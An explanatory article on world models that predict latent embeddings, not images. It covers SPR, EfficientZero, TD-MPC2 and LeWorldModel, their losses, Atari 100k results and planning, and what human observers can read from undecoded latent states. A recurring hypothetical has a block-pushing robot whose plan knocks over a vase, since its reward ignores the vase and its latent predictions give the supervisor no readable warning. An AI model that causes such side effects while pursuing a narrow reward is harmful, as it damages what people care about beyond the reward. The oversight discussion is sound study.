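# Self-predictive and joint-embedding world models: learning without reconstruction, and what people can still read

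## What does it mean to predict a representation instead of an image?

A world model is a learned model that predicts how a situation will change, usually given an agent's actions. A robot or a game-playing program can use one to compare the likely results of several actions before taking any of them. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, trace one early version to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who gave a controller an extra module that learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. Many later models take a camera frame and a motor command and generate the frame that should come next. Self-predictive and joint-embedding world models instead turn each frame into a list of numbers and learn to predict the next frame's list, without generating the frame itself.

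Suppose a camera films a robot arm that has to push a block across a table to a marked spot. A vase stands nearby, and leaves move in the wind outside a window behind the table. The task involves only the block, though the vase's owner would also want the robot to keep track of the vase. Nobody needs it to track the leaves, but they may cover far more of the picture than the block does.

### The parts of a world model

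The encoder is the network that turns an observation, here a camera frame, into a much shorter list of numbers called the latent state, or embedding. Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a colour image 224 pixels on a side, which holds 150,528 numbers, and an embedding of roughly 1,024. Some models compress further. The encoder in *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), built for simulated block-pushing and similar tasks, produces an embedding of 192 numbers.

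The predictor, or transition model, computes the next latent state from the current one and an action. Writing $o_t$ for the frame at time $t$, $a_t$ for the action and $z_t$ for the latent state, with a hat for anything predicted:

$$z_t = \mathrm{enc}(o_t), \qquad \hat z_{t+1} = \mathrm{pred}(z_t, a_t)$$

For the robot, $a_t$ might be "move the gripper two centimetres to the left", and $\hat z_{t+1}$ is the model's estimate of what the encoder will output once the gripper has moved.

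LeWorldModel needs no other parts, but many systems add heads, small networks that each estimate one quantity from the latent state. A reward head estimates the score the task gives at that step, and a value head estimates the total future reward, with later rewards counting for less. A decoder turns a latent state back into an image. Zidan and colleagues list the decoder as optional and say it can supply an error signal for training and let people see what the model predicts.

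### Two losses

A loss is the number that training tries to make small. If the model has a decoder, its designer can compare pictures. Without one, the designer can compare embeddings:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reconstruction}} = \lVert \mathrm{dec}(\hat z_{t+1}) - o_{t+1} \rVert^2$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{self-prediction}} = \lVert \hat z_{t+1} - \mathrm{enc}(o_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

Both losses subtract one list from the other entry by entry, square the differences and add them up. But the reconstruction loss covers every pixel. Suppose the window takes up 80 by 80 pixels of the frame and the block 20 by 20. The window has sixteen times as many pixels, so if the model gets both equally wrong per pixel, the leaves contribute sixteen times as much to the loss as the block. Murphy's overview uses the term "objective mismatch" for the likely result in a model of limited size, where training can favour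 the background over small moving objects because the background accounts for most of the squared error.

The self-prediction loss contains no pixels, so if the encoder omits a tree's leaves from the embedding, the model is not penalized for failing to predict them. Much of the work is motivated by the hope that the encoder will omit such details. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), which describes a video model from Meta, says that the model should learn the trajectory of a moving object and ignore the exact position of each leaf on a tree.

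The reconstruction loss compares the prediction with a camera frame, which training cannot change. With the self-prediction loss, the encoder produces both the predictor's input and its target, so training can lower the error by changing the target. An encoder that gives every frame the same embedding brings the loss to zero but keeps no information about the block. Researchers call this failure collapse.

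### Where the training signal comes from

The best-known system that learns by reconstruction is Dreamer. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) ran its third version on more than 150 tasks with a single configuration. It was the first program to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human data or a hand-made curriculum. Dreamer's latent state combines a memory of the past with an encoding of the present frame, and the decoder reconstructs the present frame from both. According to *MuDreamer* (2024), all information about the observation therefore has to pass through the hidden state.

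In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) trained their system, MuZero, to predict only the reward, the value and the policy, which is the rule for choosing actions. The hidden state did not have to match the true state of the game or hold enough information to redraw the screen. They write that it has "no semantics of environment state attached to it".

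The principle behind this is value equivalence, the requirement that a model predict rewards and values correctly, whatever else it gets wrong. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made it exact. Take a policy $\pi$, any function $v$ that assigns a number to each state, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The Bellman update of $v$ is

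$$(\mathcal{T}_\pi v)(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(s,A) + \gamma\, v(S') \,\big]$$

where $A$ is the action that $\pi$ picks in state $s$ and $S'$ is the state that follows. In words: the reward now, plus the discounted worth of wherever the action leads. Repeating the update from any starting $v$ eventually gives the policy's true value, which is why planning methods rely on it. A model has its own version of the update, which uses the model's rewards and next states in place of the real ones. Two models are value equivalent, with respect to a chosen set of policies and a chosen set of functions, if their updates agree for every policy and every function in those sets.

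Suppose the robot earns a reward of 1 when the block reaches its spot and 0 otherwise, and the vase stands where it cannot get in the way of the arm or the block. A model that leaves out the vase then gives the same updates as a perfect model for every $v$ that depends only on the arm and the block. If we add a function whose value drops when the vase breaks, and a policy that swings the arm far enough to hit it, the updates differ and the two models are no longer equivalent. Grimm and colleagues proved more generally that adding policies and functions can only shrink the set of equivalent models, and that with enough of them only the true model remains.

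They also argued that this standard is better than the usual one of fitting a model to observed transitions by maximum likelihood. That method may produce a model that is not value equivalent, even when the same class of models contains one that is, because it uses some of the model's limited capacity on transitions that planning never uses. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) likewise presents it as a strength that value-equivalent models can ignore aspects of the environment unrelated to the task. This is a strength as long as the reward covers everything people care about, but the robot's reward does not cover the vase.

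A more practical problem with reward is that it is often sparse. The robot gets a 0 on almost every frame. Murphy's overview gives this as the usual reason for adding self-prediction, since every frame but the last has a next frame to predict and so provides an error to learn from. Maes and colleagues used no reward, only recorded frames and actions. Their model is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a design that predicts the embedding of one part of the data from the embedding of another. According to *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026), this kind of training preserves information that helps predict another embedding, whereas reconstruction preserves information that helps redraw the observation.

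Real systems mix these signals. Dreamer has a reward head and also a latent prediction loss, which trains its predictor to match the encoder's output for the next frame. (Both outputs are probability distributions, so the loss measures the divergence between them instead of a squared error.) It still belongs under reconstruction because, when Hafner and colleagues blocked one signal at a time from shaping the latent state, performance on a set of 14 tasks depended mostly on the reconstruction signal and much less on reward and value.

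The table follows the classification in Murphy's overview and adds Dreamer's further terms and LeWorldModel. EfficientZero builds on MuZero and learns to play Atari games from little data. TD-MPC2 is a planner for continuous control, such as moving simulated limbs.

| System | Loss on the decoded image | Loss on reward or value | Loss on the next latent state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer | yes | yes | yes |
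| MuZero | no | yes | no |
| EfficientZero | no | yes | yes |
| TD-MPC2 | no | yes | yes |
| LeWorldModel | no | no | yes |

Some theory supports pairing reward prediction with latent prediction. Murphy's overview cites a proof by Ni and colleagues that a representation is sufficient for value equivalence if it can be used to predict both the reward and the next latent state.

A designer can also change the training signal and keep most of the architecture. MuDreamer removes the pixel loss from Dreamer. *Dreamer-CDP* (2026) replaces that loss with a prediction of the next continuous representation. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) compares the original Dreamer with two more variants, one of which aligns the latent state with the encoder's embedding of the current frame.

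### Rollouts, planning and what a person can see

To look more than one step ahead, a program feeds the predictor its own output. It encodes the present frame, predicts the next latent state from a first action, then uses that prediction and a second action to predict the state after it, and so on. This chain of predictions is called a rollout. The program receives no new camera frames during a rollout, so errors accumulate as the rollout gets longer. Dreamer trains a policy on rollouts, and the policy then acts without looking ahead. Other systems use rollouts to plan while the robot is operating.

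In LeWorldModel, a person supplies a picture of the goal, such as the block on its spot, and the encoder turns it into a goal embedding $z_g$. The program draws a batch of random action sequences, runs a rollout of $H$ steps for each, and scores each by $\lVert \hat z_H - z_g \rVert^2$, the squared distance between the last predicted state and the goal. It keeps the best sequences, draws new ones close to them, and repeats. The robot carries out only the first few actions of the best sequence, then the camera takes a new frame and the search starts again. This method of planning, acting briefly and replanning is usually called model predictive control. Replanning limits the accumulated error. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), makes the same point about robots in general, which need feedback from new observations to correct for what they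 did not expect.

Now put a person beside the robot who wants to look over the winning plan before the arm moves. If the model has a decoder, that person can turn each predicted state into a picture. Hafner and colleagues did this for a maze and for a four-legged robot: they gave Dreamer five real images and the full list of actions, and decoded the next 45 frames from the model's predictions alone. Without a decoder, the person gets the latent states as they are. For the block the two might look like this (the numbers are made up, but a real list would be no easier to read):

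| Step | Model with a decoder | Model without a decoder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A picture of the gripper touching the block | 0.41, −1.07, 0.88, and 189 more |
| 5 | A picture of the block halfway across, with the arm close to the vase | −0.23, −0.95, 1.31, and 189 more |
| 10 | A picture of the block on its spot and the vase on its side | 0.07, 0.62, 1.19, and 189 more |

Anyone looking at the pictures would stop the robot, but someone reading the lists would not know to, even if the vase's fall has changed some of the numbers, because no entry has a fixed meaning. If we rotate all the embeddings by the same rotation $R$ and adjust the predictor to match, distances stay the same, $\lVert R\hat z - Rz \rVert = \lVert \hat z - z \rVert$, so neither the self-prediction loss nor the distance to the goal changes. The loss therefore does not favour putting the block's position into entry 17 over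 spreading it across forty entries. *Constrained latent state modeling* (Quellec, 2026) describes the general problem, which statisticians call non-identifiability: separate training runs can meet the same objective equally well with differently organised representations.

The numbers in a representation are also unlabeled when a model is trained by reconstruction, but that model has a decoder that can turn them into an image people can look at. *Probing the Latent World* (2026) treats the difficulty of reading a JEPA as a structural consequence of leaving the decoder out. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) calls this kind of latent prediction efficient for a planner but "not directly auditable by humans".

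The decoded frames can also mislead. Dreamer's policy works on the latent states and never uses the frames, so a person sees a second network's rendering of the prediction, which can contain its own errors. A reward head adds one readable number to each step. For the plan in the table, that number would rise to 1 at step 10 whether or not the vase had fallen.

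## How do SPR and EfficientZero use self-prediction in Atari games?

Self-prediction gives a program something to learn from on frames where it earns no reward. This matters most when frames are scarce, and in 2020 and 2021 two research groups tested the idea on Atari 100k, a benchmark that restricts them. Kaiser and colleagues introduced it in 2019, and it consists of 26 Atari video games. A program may take 100,000 steps in each game before it is evaluated. Each step repeats one action for four frames, which gives 400,000 frames, or a little under two hours of play. The human testers whose scores serve as the reference also had about two hours to practise. Atari programs of the time usually trained for 50 million steps, roughly 39 days of play.

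Because every game counts points differently, researchers rescale the results:

$$\text{human-normalised score} = \frac{\text{program} - \text{random play}}{\text{human} - \text{random play}}$$

In Pong, random play scores −20.7 points and the human tester scored 14.6. On a scale where random play is 0 and the human tester is 1, SPR's score of −5.9 becomes 0.42 and EfficientZero's 20.1 becomes 1.16. Papers report either the median or the mean of these rescaled scores over the 26 games, and the two can differ widely. In Breakout, EfficientZero scored 414 and the human tester about 30. This gives EfficientZero a rescaled score of 14.3, which adds 0.55 to its mean.

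### SPR: a predictor that only trains the encoder

Schwarzer, Anand and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Self-Predictive Representations*, started from Rainbow, an existing program that learns by Q-learning. A Q-learner estimates, for each available action, how much reward will follow if it takes that action now, and it mostly picks the action with the highest estimate. Rainbow has no world model. SPR trains one beside it, on sequences from a store of past play:

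1. The online encoder, the one that training updates directly, turns the last four frames into a latent state $z_t$.
2. The predictor runs a five-step rollout from $z_t$, using the actions that the program actually took, and computes $\hat z_{t+1}$ to $\hat z_{t+5}$.
3. The target encoder computes a latent state for each of the five later observations. Its weights $\theta_m$ follow the online encoder's weights $\theta_o$ by the rule $\theta_m \leftarrow \tau\theta_m + (1-\tau)\theta_o$, and the loss has no direct influence on them.
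4. A projection head, a small network, maps each latent state to a shorter vector. On the predicted side, a prediction head then adjusts the result. Call the two outcomes $\hat y_{t+k}$ (predicted) and $y_{t+k}$ (target).
5. The loss adds up how well the two agree in direction:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPR}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{5} \frac{\hat y_{t+k} \cdot y_{t+k}}{\lVert \hat y_{t+k}\rVert\,\lVert y_{t+k}\rVert}$$

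Each term is a cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two vectors point the same way, whatever their lengths. The lowest possible loss is therefore −5. Training minimises this loss together with Rainbow's own:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{Q-learning}} + 2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPR}}$$

The full method also uses data augmentation. It shifts each image by up to four pixels and slightly changes its brightness, with separate random changes for the input and the targets, so the encoder has to learn to give slightly different images nearly the same state. With augmentation, Schwarzer and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0, which makes the target encoder an exact copy of the online encoder with its gradient blocked. Without augmentation, they set $\tau$ to 0.99, which makes the target encoder a slow moving average of the online encoder.

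While playing, SPR encodes the current frames, computes Q-estimates and acts, without running its predictor. The predictor affects play only through training, when its errors change the encoder and one layer of the Q-network that doubles as the projection head. The paper leaves planning with the predictor to future work. A robot arm that learned this way would have no plan for the block, so people could inspect only a list of actions with an estimated reward for each.

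SPR reached a median score of 0.415 and a mean of 0.704, averaged over ten training runs per game. The best earlier median was 0.268. SPR beat the human tester in 7 of the 26 games. SimPLe, the pixel-predicting system that came with the benchmark, had a median of 0.144 and needed about 500 hours of computing per game, while SPR needed 4.6.

Some of that gain came from augmentation. Schwarzer and colleagues also ran Rainbow under their own settings, which makes it possible to separate the two:

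| | Without augmentation | With augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Rainbow alone, median (mean) | 0.204 (0.240) | 0.346 (0.480) |
| Rainbow with the SPR loss, median (mean) | 0.307 (0.463) | 0.415 (0.704) |

Augmentation alone raised the median score slightly more than self-prediction alone did. Adding self-prediction to augmentation raised the median by about 0.07 and the mean by 0.22.

They then took the method apart. All the variants below use augmentation:

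| Variant | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Full SPR, five steps ahead | 0.415 | 0.704 |
| Rainbow, no SPR loss | 0.346 | 0.480 |
| Prediction only one step ahead | 0.301 | 0.570 |
| No prediction in time, only matching altered copies of a frame | 0.271 | 0.507 |
| Gradient allowed through the targets | 0.278 | 0.515 |
| No projection or prediction heads | 0.171 | 0.437 |
| Squared error without normalised lengths | 0.040 | 0.047 |

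The last row uses the plain squared error with which self-prediction was introduced above, and with it the program played only slightly better than at random. Letting the gradient through the targets also lowered scores, which Schwarzer and colleagues attribute to collapse (a later section explains how blocking the gradient helps). Scores rose with the number of predicted steps up to about five, after which only some games still improved.

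All five variants with one part of the self-prediction loss removed have a lower median score than Rainbow without self-prediction, though three of them have a higher mean. According to the paper, a handful of games determine the median, so small differences in it deserve little weight.

### Why MuZero's training signal was too weak

MuZero does plan with its model, and it learns the model without any self-prediction. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained it on recorded sequences of play. The encoder processes the observations up to time $t$, and the predictor then runs through the next five recorded actions. At every step, heads estimate the reward $\hat r$, the value $\hat v$ and the policy $\hat p$. The loss compares each with a target:

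$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MuZero}} = \sum_{k=0}^{5}\Big[\ell^{r}(r_{t+k}, \hat r_{t+k}) + \ell^{v}(G_{t+k}, \hat v_{t+k}) + \ell^{p}(\pi_{t+k}, \hat p_{t+k})\Big] + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here $r$ is the reward the game gave, and $G$ is the sum of the next few discounted rewards plus an estimate of the value of the state after them. $\pi$ is the distribution over actions that MuZero's search produced at that moment. The last term keeps the weights $\theta$ small.

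Such training works when there is plenty of gameplay to learn from. MuZero reached a median score of 2,041% of the human level across 57 Atari games after 20 billion frames, and a version that made better use of old data reached 731% after 200 million. Atari 100k allows only 400,000 frames. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) ran MuZero under that limit in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* and got a median of 22.7%, about half of SPR's.

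The EfficientZero paper attributes MuZero's poor performance on limited data partly to a weak training signal. Rewards are sparse, and each is a single number. The value target is noisy because it depends partly on the network's own estimates. The policy target comes from a search that relies on the model still being learned. EfficientZero's network encodes the next frame as 2,304 numbers, so comparing the predicted state with that encoding provides far more information for correcting the model.

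### EfficientZero's consistency loss

Ye and colleagues called their version of MuZero EfficientZero and added this term:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{consistency}} = -\cos\Big(P_2\big(P_1(\hat z_{t+1})\big),\ \mathrm{sg}\big[P_1(z_{t+1})\big]\Big), \qquad z_{t+1} = \mathrm{enc}(o_{t+1})$$

$P_1$ and $P_2$ are small networks that correspond to SPR's projection and prediction heads, and sg marks the stop-gradient. The loss takes its form from SimSiam, a method for learning from still images that makes two altered copies of a picture and pulls their embeddings together. EfficientZero uses two successive frames instead of two copies, and runs the predictor on the earlier one. The stop-gradient applies to the encoding of the real next frame. Ye and colleagues reasoned that this encoding is probably more accurate than the prediction, so the prediction should move towards it. They applied the loss at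 each of five predicted steps and gave it a weight of 2, as in SPR. The small remaining difference is that EfficientZero's targets come from the current encoder instead of a moving average. SPR does the same when $\tau$ is 0.

EfficientZero instead uses its predictions to plan. Before each move, it runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible futures over 50 simulations. Each simulation starts at the encoding of the current frames and follows actions down the tree. At each branch, it picks the action with the highest sum of estimated value and a bonus for actions that the policy head favours and the search has seldom tried. When it takes an action not yet in the tree, the predictor computes the next latent state, the heads estimate reward, value and policy there, and the search updates the estimates along the path. After the last simulation, the search recommends the actions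 it visited most often.

Only the root of this search tree encodes what the game screen showed. All the other states are predictions, and the heads must estimate rewards and values from them. A bad prediction can therefore change EfficientZero's next move, whereas in SPR it has no effect during play. Ye and colleagues decoded images from both kinds of state (described in a later section), and the images suggest that the predicted states drift away from the encoded ones without the consistency loss.

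EfficientZero made two other changes to MuZero. It predicts the sum of rewards over several steps, because it is easier to predict that a player will lose the ball in Pong than to predict the exact frame when it will happen. It also uses the current model to recompute value targets for old play, since an earlier and weaker policy generated that play.

With all three changes, EfficientZero reached a mean of 194.3% and a median of 109.0% of the human score. (One paragraph of the paper gives 190.4% and 116.0%, but the abstract and the full table both give the first pair.) It was the first program to pass the human level on this benchmark, and it beat the human testers in 14 of the 26 games. In others it did far worse than they did, such as Private Eye, where it scored 97 points against the human score of 69,571. SPR had a much lower average but scored higher than EfficientZero in 9 games.

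Ye and colleagues removed the changes one at a time. The loss of the consistency term hurt most:

| Version of EfficientZero | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 1.090 | 1.943 |
| Without the consistency loss | 0.340 | 0.881 |
| Without summed reward prediction | 0.552 | 1.482 |
| Without recomputed value targets | 0.836 | 1.475 |

Without the consistency loss, EfficientZero's scores fell in 21 games, stayed the same in Freeway and rose slightly in four, so the paper overstates this when it describes the results as much poorer in every game. The overall effect is still large, and augmentation does not explain it. In a test on eight games, EfficientZero without augmentation did somewhat worse in six and better in two, but it beat the version without the consistency loss in all eight. Each full score comes from only three training runs, so the single-game numbers are rough.

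### Where the loss does not help

Ye and colleagues mention an earlier test of a similar loss by de Vries and colleagues, which found mixed effects in two simple environments without images. In *LightZero*, Niu, Pu and colleagues (2023) tested this more systematically. They built a common code base for MuZero and its relatives, and trained MuZero with the consistency loss at weight 2 and at weight 0, keeping the other settings the same.

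In Pong, which the program sees as images, removing the consistency loss caused a large drop in performance. In LunarLander, where the program receives a few numbers describing the spacecraft, the loss gave a small advantage. In tic-tac-toe the loss did not help, and it slowed early learning when Niu and colleagues switched the optimiser to stochastic gradient descent. Over the course of training, the cosine similarity between predicted and encoded states rose from 0.875 to 0.987 in Pong but fell from 0.782 to 0.662 in tic-tac-toe. Their explanation is that successive boards differ in only one square, so a badly tuned consistency loss can interfere with the rest of training. Tic-tac-toe is a very small game, and slower early learning does not necessarily lead to a worse final result, so these findings are weak evidence about chess or Go.

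The benefit of the self-prediction loss also depends on more than whether the input is images. Niu and colleagues found that the loss made little difference in Ms. Pacman, one of six Atari games they compared. But in a grid maze with no images, where the program earns a reward only on reaching the goal, MuZero came close to the best possible score with the loss and made no real progress without it. The maze result fits the original argument about sparse rewards.

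SPR failed more clearly in *Sliding Puzzles Gym* (de Oliveira, Martins and colleagues, 2025), where the task is to solve a puzzle of eight sliding tiles with a photograph cut up across them. When the photograph was always the same, soft actor-critic, a standard program without a world model, needed 0.33 million steps to solve the puzzle 80% of the time. With the SPR loss added, it needed 2.09 million. With ten photographs, the plain program needed 2.03 million steps, and the SPR version had still not reached 80% after 10 million. de Oliveira and colleagues suggest that the loss favours latent states that change smoothly, whereas one slide moves a whole patch of the picture. They tested methods mostly with standard settings, so careful tuning might narrow the gap. Adding a reconstruction loss also slowed the program with one photograph, to 1.04 million steps, so the harm was not unique to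 self-prediction.

### What followed, and the benchmark today

EfficientZero's results left open whether search or the richer training signal explained its performance. Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2023), in *Bigger, Better, Faster*, showed that search was not essential. Their program, BBF, builds on SPR and also acts without planning, but it has a much larger network, makes eight training updates per step of play, and periodically resets some of its weights. It performed about as well as EfficientZero and exceeded the human level on the interquartile mean, which is the average after dropping the best and worst quarters of all runs. A training run took ten hours on half a graphics processor and one CPU core, while EfficientZero used four graphics processors and about 512 CPU cores for 8.5 hours.

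BBF kept the SPR loss, and removing it lowered the scores substantially. Schwarzer and colleagues found it striking that BBF and EfficientZero use nearly the same self-prediction loss despite being so different otherwise. They noted that this seems to contradict the 2022 argument by Li and colleagues that self-supervised learning from pixels does not improve reinforcement learning. But Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning*, which still named BBF as the best program on the benchmark in 2024, ranks the SPR loss sixth in importance among BBF's components, behind the larger network, the extra updates and the resets. The loss may also help mainly early in training. When Schwarzer and colleagues let the original SPR continue to a million steps, its scores levelled off.

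*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) instead kept the planning and left the consistency loss unchanged. Its new search samples a limited set of candidate actions, so the method also works for continuous commands such as the movements of a robot's joints. With 50,000 to 200,000 steps of experience, it outscored DreamerV3 on 50 of 66 tasks in Atari and simulated control.

Researchers still use Atari 100k in 2026, although programs passed the average human level on it long ago. *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) treats it as a key test of learning from little data, and *JEDI* (2026) uses its 26 games to test a joint-embedding world model built on diffusion, the noise-removal technique behind many image generators. Some groups have moved to the harder task of using one model for all the games. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026)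 reports 110.4% of the human score that way, close to the 114.2% measured in the same paper for STORM, an earlier system.

Comparing such numbers across papers is risky because some papers report medians and others report means or interquartile means, and because scores on single games vary a great deal from run to run. *NASDAQ* (2026) reran SPR as a baseline and got an average of 180 points in Bank Heist, with a 95% interval from 34 to 432, while the original paper reported 381.

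The SPR loss is still used. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) combined five copies of BBF, each with its own SPR predictor, and averaged their value estimates. The interquartile mean rose from 0.84 for a single BBF to 0.96, with about eight times the compute. A single BBF widened to roughly the same total size scored 0.72. Both BBF scores are below the human-level score of 2023 because Feigenbaum and colleagues had enough compute for only two training updates per step instead of eight. They expect their ensemble to improve with more updates, as BBF did, but have not tested this.

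## How does TD-MPC2 plan without a decoder?

An Atari joystick allows at most 18 actions, so EfficientZero can try them one by one in its search tree. A robot arm takes a list of real numbers at every step, such as how far to move the gripper in each direction, and there are too many possible lists to try them all. *TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) describes a planner for this kind of control. Much like LeWorldModel, it samples action sequences and refines the best ones, but it scores them by predicted reward and value instead of by their distance from a goal picture. The name combines temporal-difference learning, which trains a value estimate to match the reward just received plus the estimate for the next state, with model predictive control. A first version, TD-MPC, appeared in 2022.

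### Five networks and one loss

TD-MPC2 has an encoder, a predictor, a reward head, a value head and a policy prior. The policy prior outputs an action directly from the latent state, which gives the search some good candidates to start from.

| Component | What it computes | Weights in the standard version |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | $z_t = \mathrm{enc}(o_t)$ | 0.17 million |
| Latent dynamics (the predictor) | $\hat z_{t+1} = \mathrm{pred}(z_t, a_t)$ | 0.84 million |
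| Reward head | $\hat r_t = R(z_t, a_t)$ | 0.63 million |
| Value head, in five copies | $\hat q_t = Q(z_t, a_t)$ | 3.16 million |
| Policy prior | $\hat a_t = p(z_t)$ | 0.58 million |

More than half of the weights sit in the five value heads. Training runs the predictor through recorded actions, as in SPR and MuZero. Four of the networks (all but the policy prior) then share this loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H} \lambda^t \Big( 20\,\underbrace{\lVert \hat z_{t+1} - \mathrm{sg}[\mathrm{enc}(o_{t+1})] \rVert^2}_{\text{self-prediction}} + 0.1\,\underbrace{\mathrm{CE}(\hat r_t, r_t)}_{\text{reward}} + 0.1\,\underbrace{\mathrm{CE}(\hat q_t, q_t)}_{\text{value}} \Big)\right]$$

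The first term is the self-prediction loss. As in EfficientZero, its target comes from the current encoder, with a stop-gradient (sg) applied. The horizon $H$ is 3, and $\lambda$ is 0.5, so each step counts half as much as the one before.

CE stands for cross-entropy. The reward and value heads spread their estimates over 101 bins on a logarithmic scale, and the cross-entropy measures how badly that spread fits the target. TD-MPC used a squared error here, which made training unstable in tasks with large rewards. The value target is

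$$q_t = r_t + \gamma\, \bar Q\big(\hat z_{t+1},\, p(\hat z_{t+1})\big)$$

where $\bar Q$ is the lower of two estimates, from slow-moving copies of two value heads picked at random. Taking the lower one counteracts a tendency to overestimate.

The self-prediction and reward losses are on different scales, so their weights of 20 and 0.1 don't make self-prediction count two hundred times as much. A reward head that assigns equal probability to all 101 bins has a cross-entropy of about 4.6, while the latent entries lie between 0 and 1, so the squared differences between them are often tiny.

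The policy prior has a separate objective, which rewards actions to which the value heads assign high values and adds a bonus for varied choices. (The 2023 paper prints that bonus with a minus sign, which would penalise variety; a 2025 follow-up has the sign that fits the description.) This objective changes only the policy prior, so it has no direct effect on what information the encoder keeps.

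*EfficientTDMPC* (2026) classifies the TD-MPC family, along with MuZero, as value-equivalent models because the reward and value heads train on predicted latent states as well as encoded ones. Training therefore includes the kind of input that the heads evaluate during planning.

### SimNorm

TD-MPC put no limit on the size of the numbers in its latent state. Its gradients sometimes exploded, and on tasks as basic as keeping a simulated two-legged walker upright, training could diverge. TD-MPC2 adds a step that Hansen and colleagues call SimNorm, adapted from work on image recognition by Lavoie and colleagues. It cuts the latent vector of 512 numbers into 64 groups of eight and passes each group through a softmax:

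$$g_j = \frac{e^{x_j/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{8} e^{x_k/\tau}}$$

With the temperature $\tau$ at 1, the value that TD-MPC2 uses, one group might come out like this:

| Before | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The eight results are positive and add up to 1. If the raw numbers were ten times as large, the first entry would rise to 0.99995 and the rest would shrink to nearly 0, but the sum would still be 1. The length of the full latent vector therefore stays between about 2.8, when the entries within each group are equal, and 8, when one entry in each group is 1 and the rest are 0. The predictor ends in the same step, so the latent values stay bounded however long the rollout is.

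SimNorm also favours groups in which a few entries are large and the others close to zero, without forcing them into that shape. A lower temperature strengthens the effect and a higher one evens the group out. (The paper's appendix has these two limits the wrong way round.)

None of this rules out collapse. An encoder that produced the eight numbers in the bottom row for every group and every camera frame would satisfy SimNorm, and the predictor could then match it with zero error. The reward and value terms penalize this, because the heads cannot use a constant latent state to distinguish a block on its spot from a block at the far edge of the table. The stop-gradient also helps, as a later section explains. But a *partial* collapse, in which the encoder loses only some information, could still add little to the loss. For example, an encoder that drops the vase, which affects neither reward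 nor value, need not do worse on any of the three terms.

### One planning step

Suppose the arm takes four numbers per step, as in the simulated table-top tasks of the Meta-World benchmark. A plan is three steps long, so it consists of twelve numbers. The planner keeps a mean and a spread for each of the twelve and refines them:

1. The encoder turns the current observation into $z_0$.
2. The planner takes over the means and spreads from its previous decision, shifted forward by one step.
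3. It works with 512 action sequences. Most are random draws from those means and spreads, and 24 come from the policy prior, which alternates with the predictor: propose an action, predict the next state, propose again.
4. The predictor rolls out every sequence, and the heads score it.
5. The planner keeps the 64 best and computes new means and spreads from them, giving higher-scoring sequences more weight.
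6. It repeats steps 3 to 5 until it has done six rounds, or eight if the body has 20 or more action numbers.
7. The robot carries out one action, drawn from the final distribution for the first step. Then a new observation arrives and everything starts again.

This procedure is a form of model predictive path integral control, or MPPI. The score in step 4 adds three predicted rewards and a final value:

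$$\text{score} = \hat r_0 + \gamma\,\hat r_1 + \gamma^2\,\hat r_2 + \gamma^3\,\hat q_3$$

The last term has to account for all the rewards after the third step. A Meta-World episode lasts 100 decisions, so the three-step rollout covers very little of it. Suppose the robot earns 1 point per step while the block is at its target, and the block is still far away. One plan pushes the block toward the target, and another lifts the arm away. Both plans have predicted rewards of 0 at every step. If the value head gives 12 for the state after the first plan and 9 for the state after the second, then with a discount of 0.95 the scores are 10.3 and 7.7. The push scores higher only because its final state has a higher estimated value.

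Because the planner relies so heavily on the value head, it plans badly when the value estimates are inaccurate. In later work on a multitask version, Hansen, Su and Wang pretrained all the networks on demonstrations and then switched to learning by trial and error. The value estimates were still inaccurate at first, so planning produced worse behaviour than simply following the policy prior. The researchers therefore biased the planner towards the policy for the first 12% of training.

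### What an observer could log

Six rounds of 512 sequences, three steps each, come to 9,216 predicted latent states for a single action. *Inference Time Policy Optimization for Offline RL with Differentiable World Models* (2026) gives about the same figure. Someone who wanted to supervise the robot could record all of it:

| Quantity | Amount per decision | What a person can read from it |
|---|---|---|
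| Encoded latent state | 512 numbers | Nothing directly |
| Predicted latent states | about 4.7 million numbers | Nothing directly |
| Candidate actions, with their means and spreads | 512 sequences per round | Where the gripper would go, and how far the search has settled |
| Predicted rewards | 3 per sequence | Expected points at each step |
| Final values | 1 per sequence, with up to five estimates behind it | Expected points after the plan ends |
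| Scores and selection weights | 1 each per sequence | Which plans the search preferred |

The multitask version also uses a list of 96 numbers to identify the task, and these are unlabeled too. A person may be able to read the observation, but it shows only the present. For the future, they have only the planned actions, the predicted rewards and values, and the scores computed from them. If the highest-scoring push also knocks over the vase, its score is still 10.3. A person might spot the danger from the planned gripper path, but only by comparing it with the vase's position and working out the collision without the model's help.

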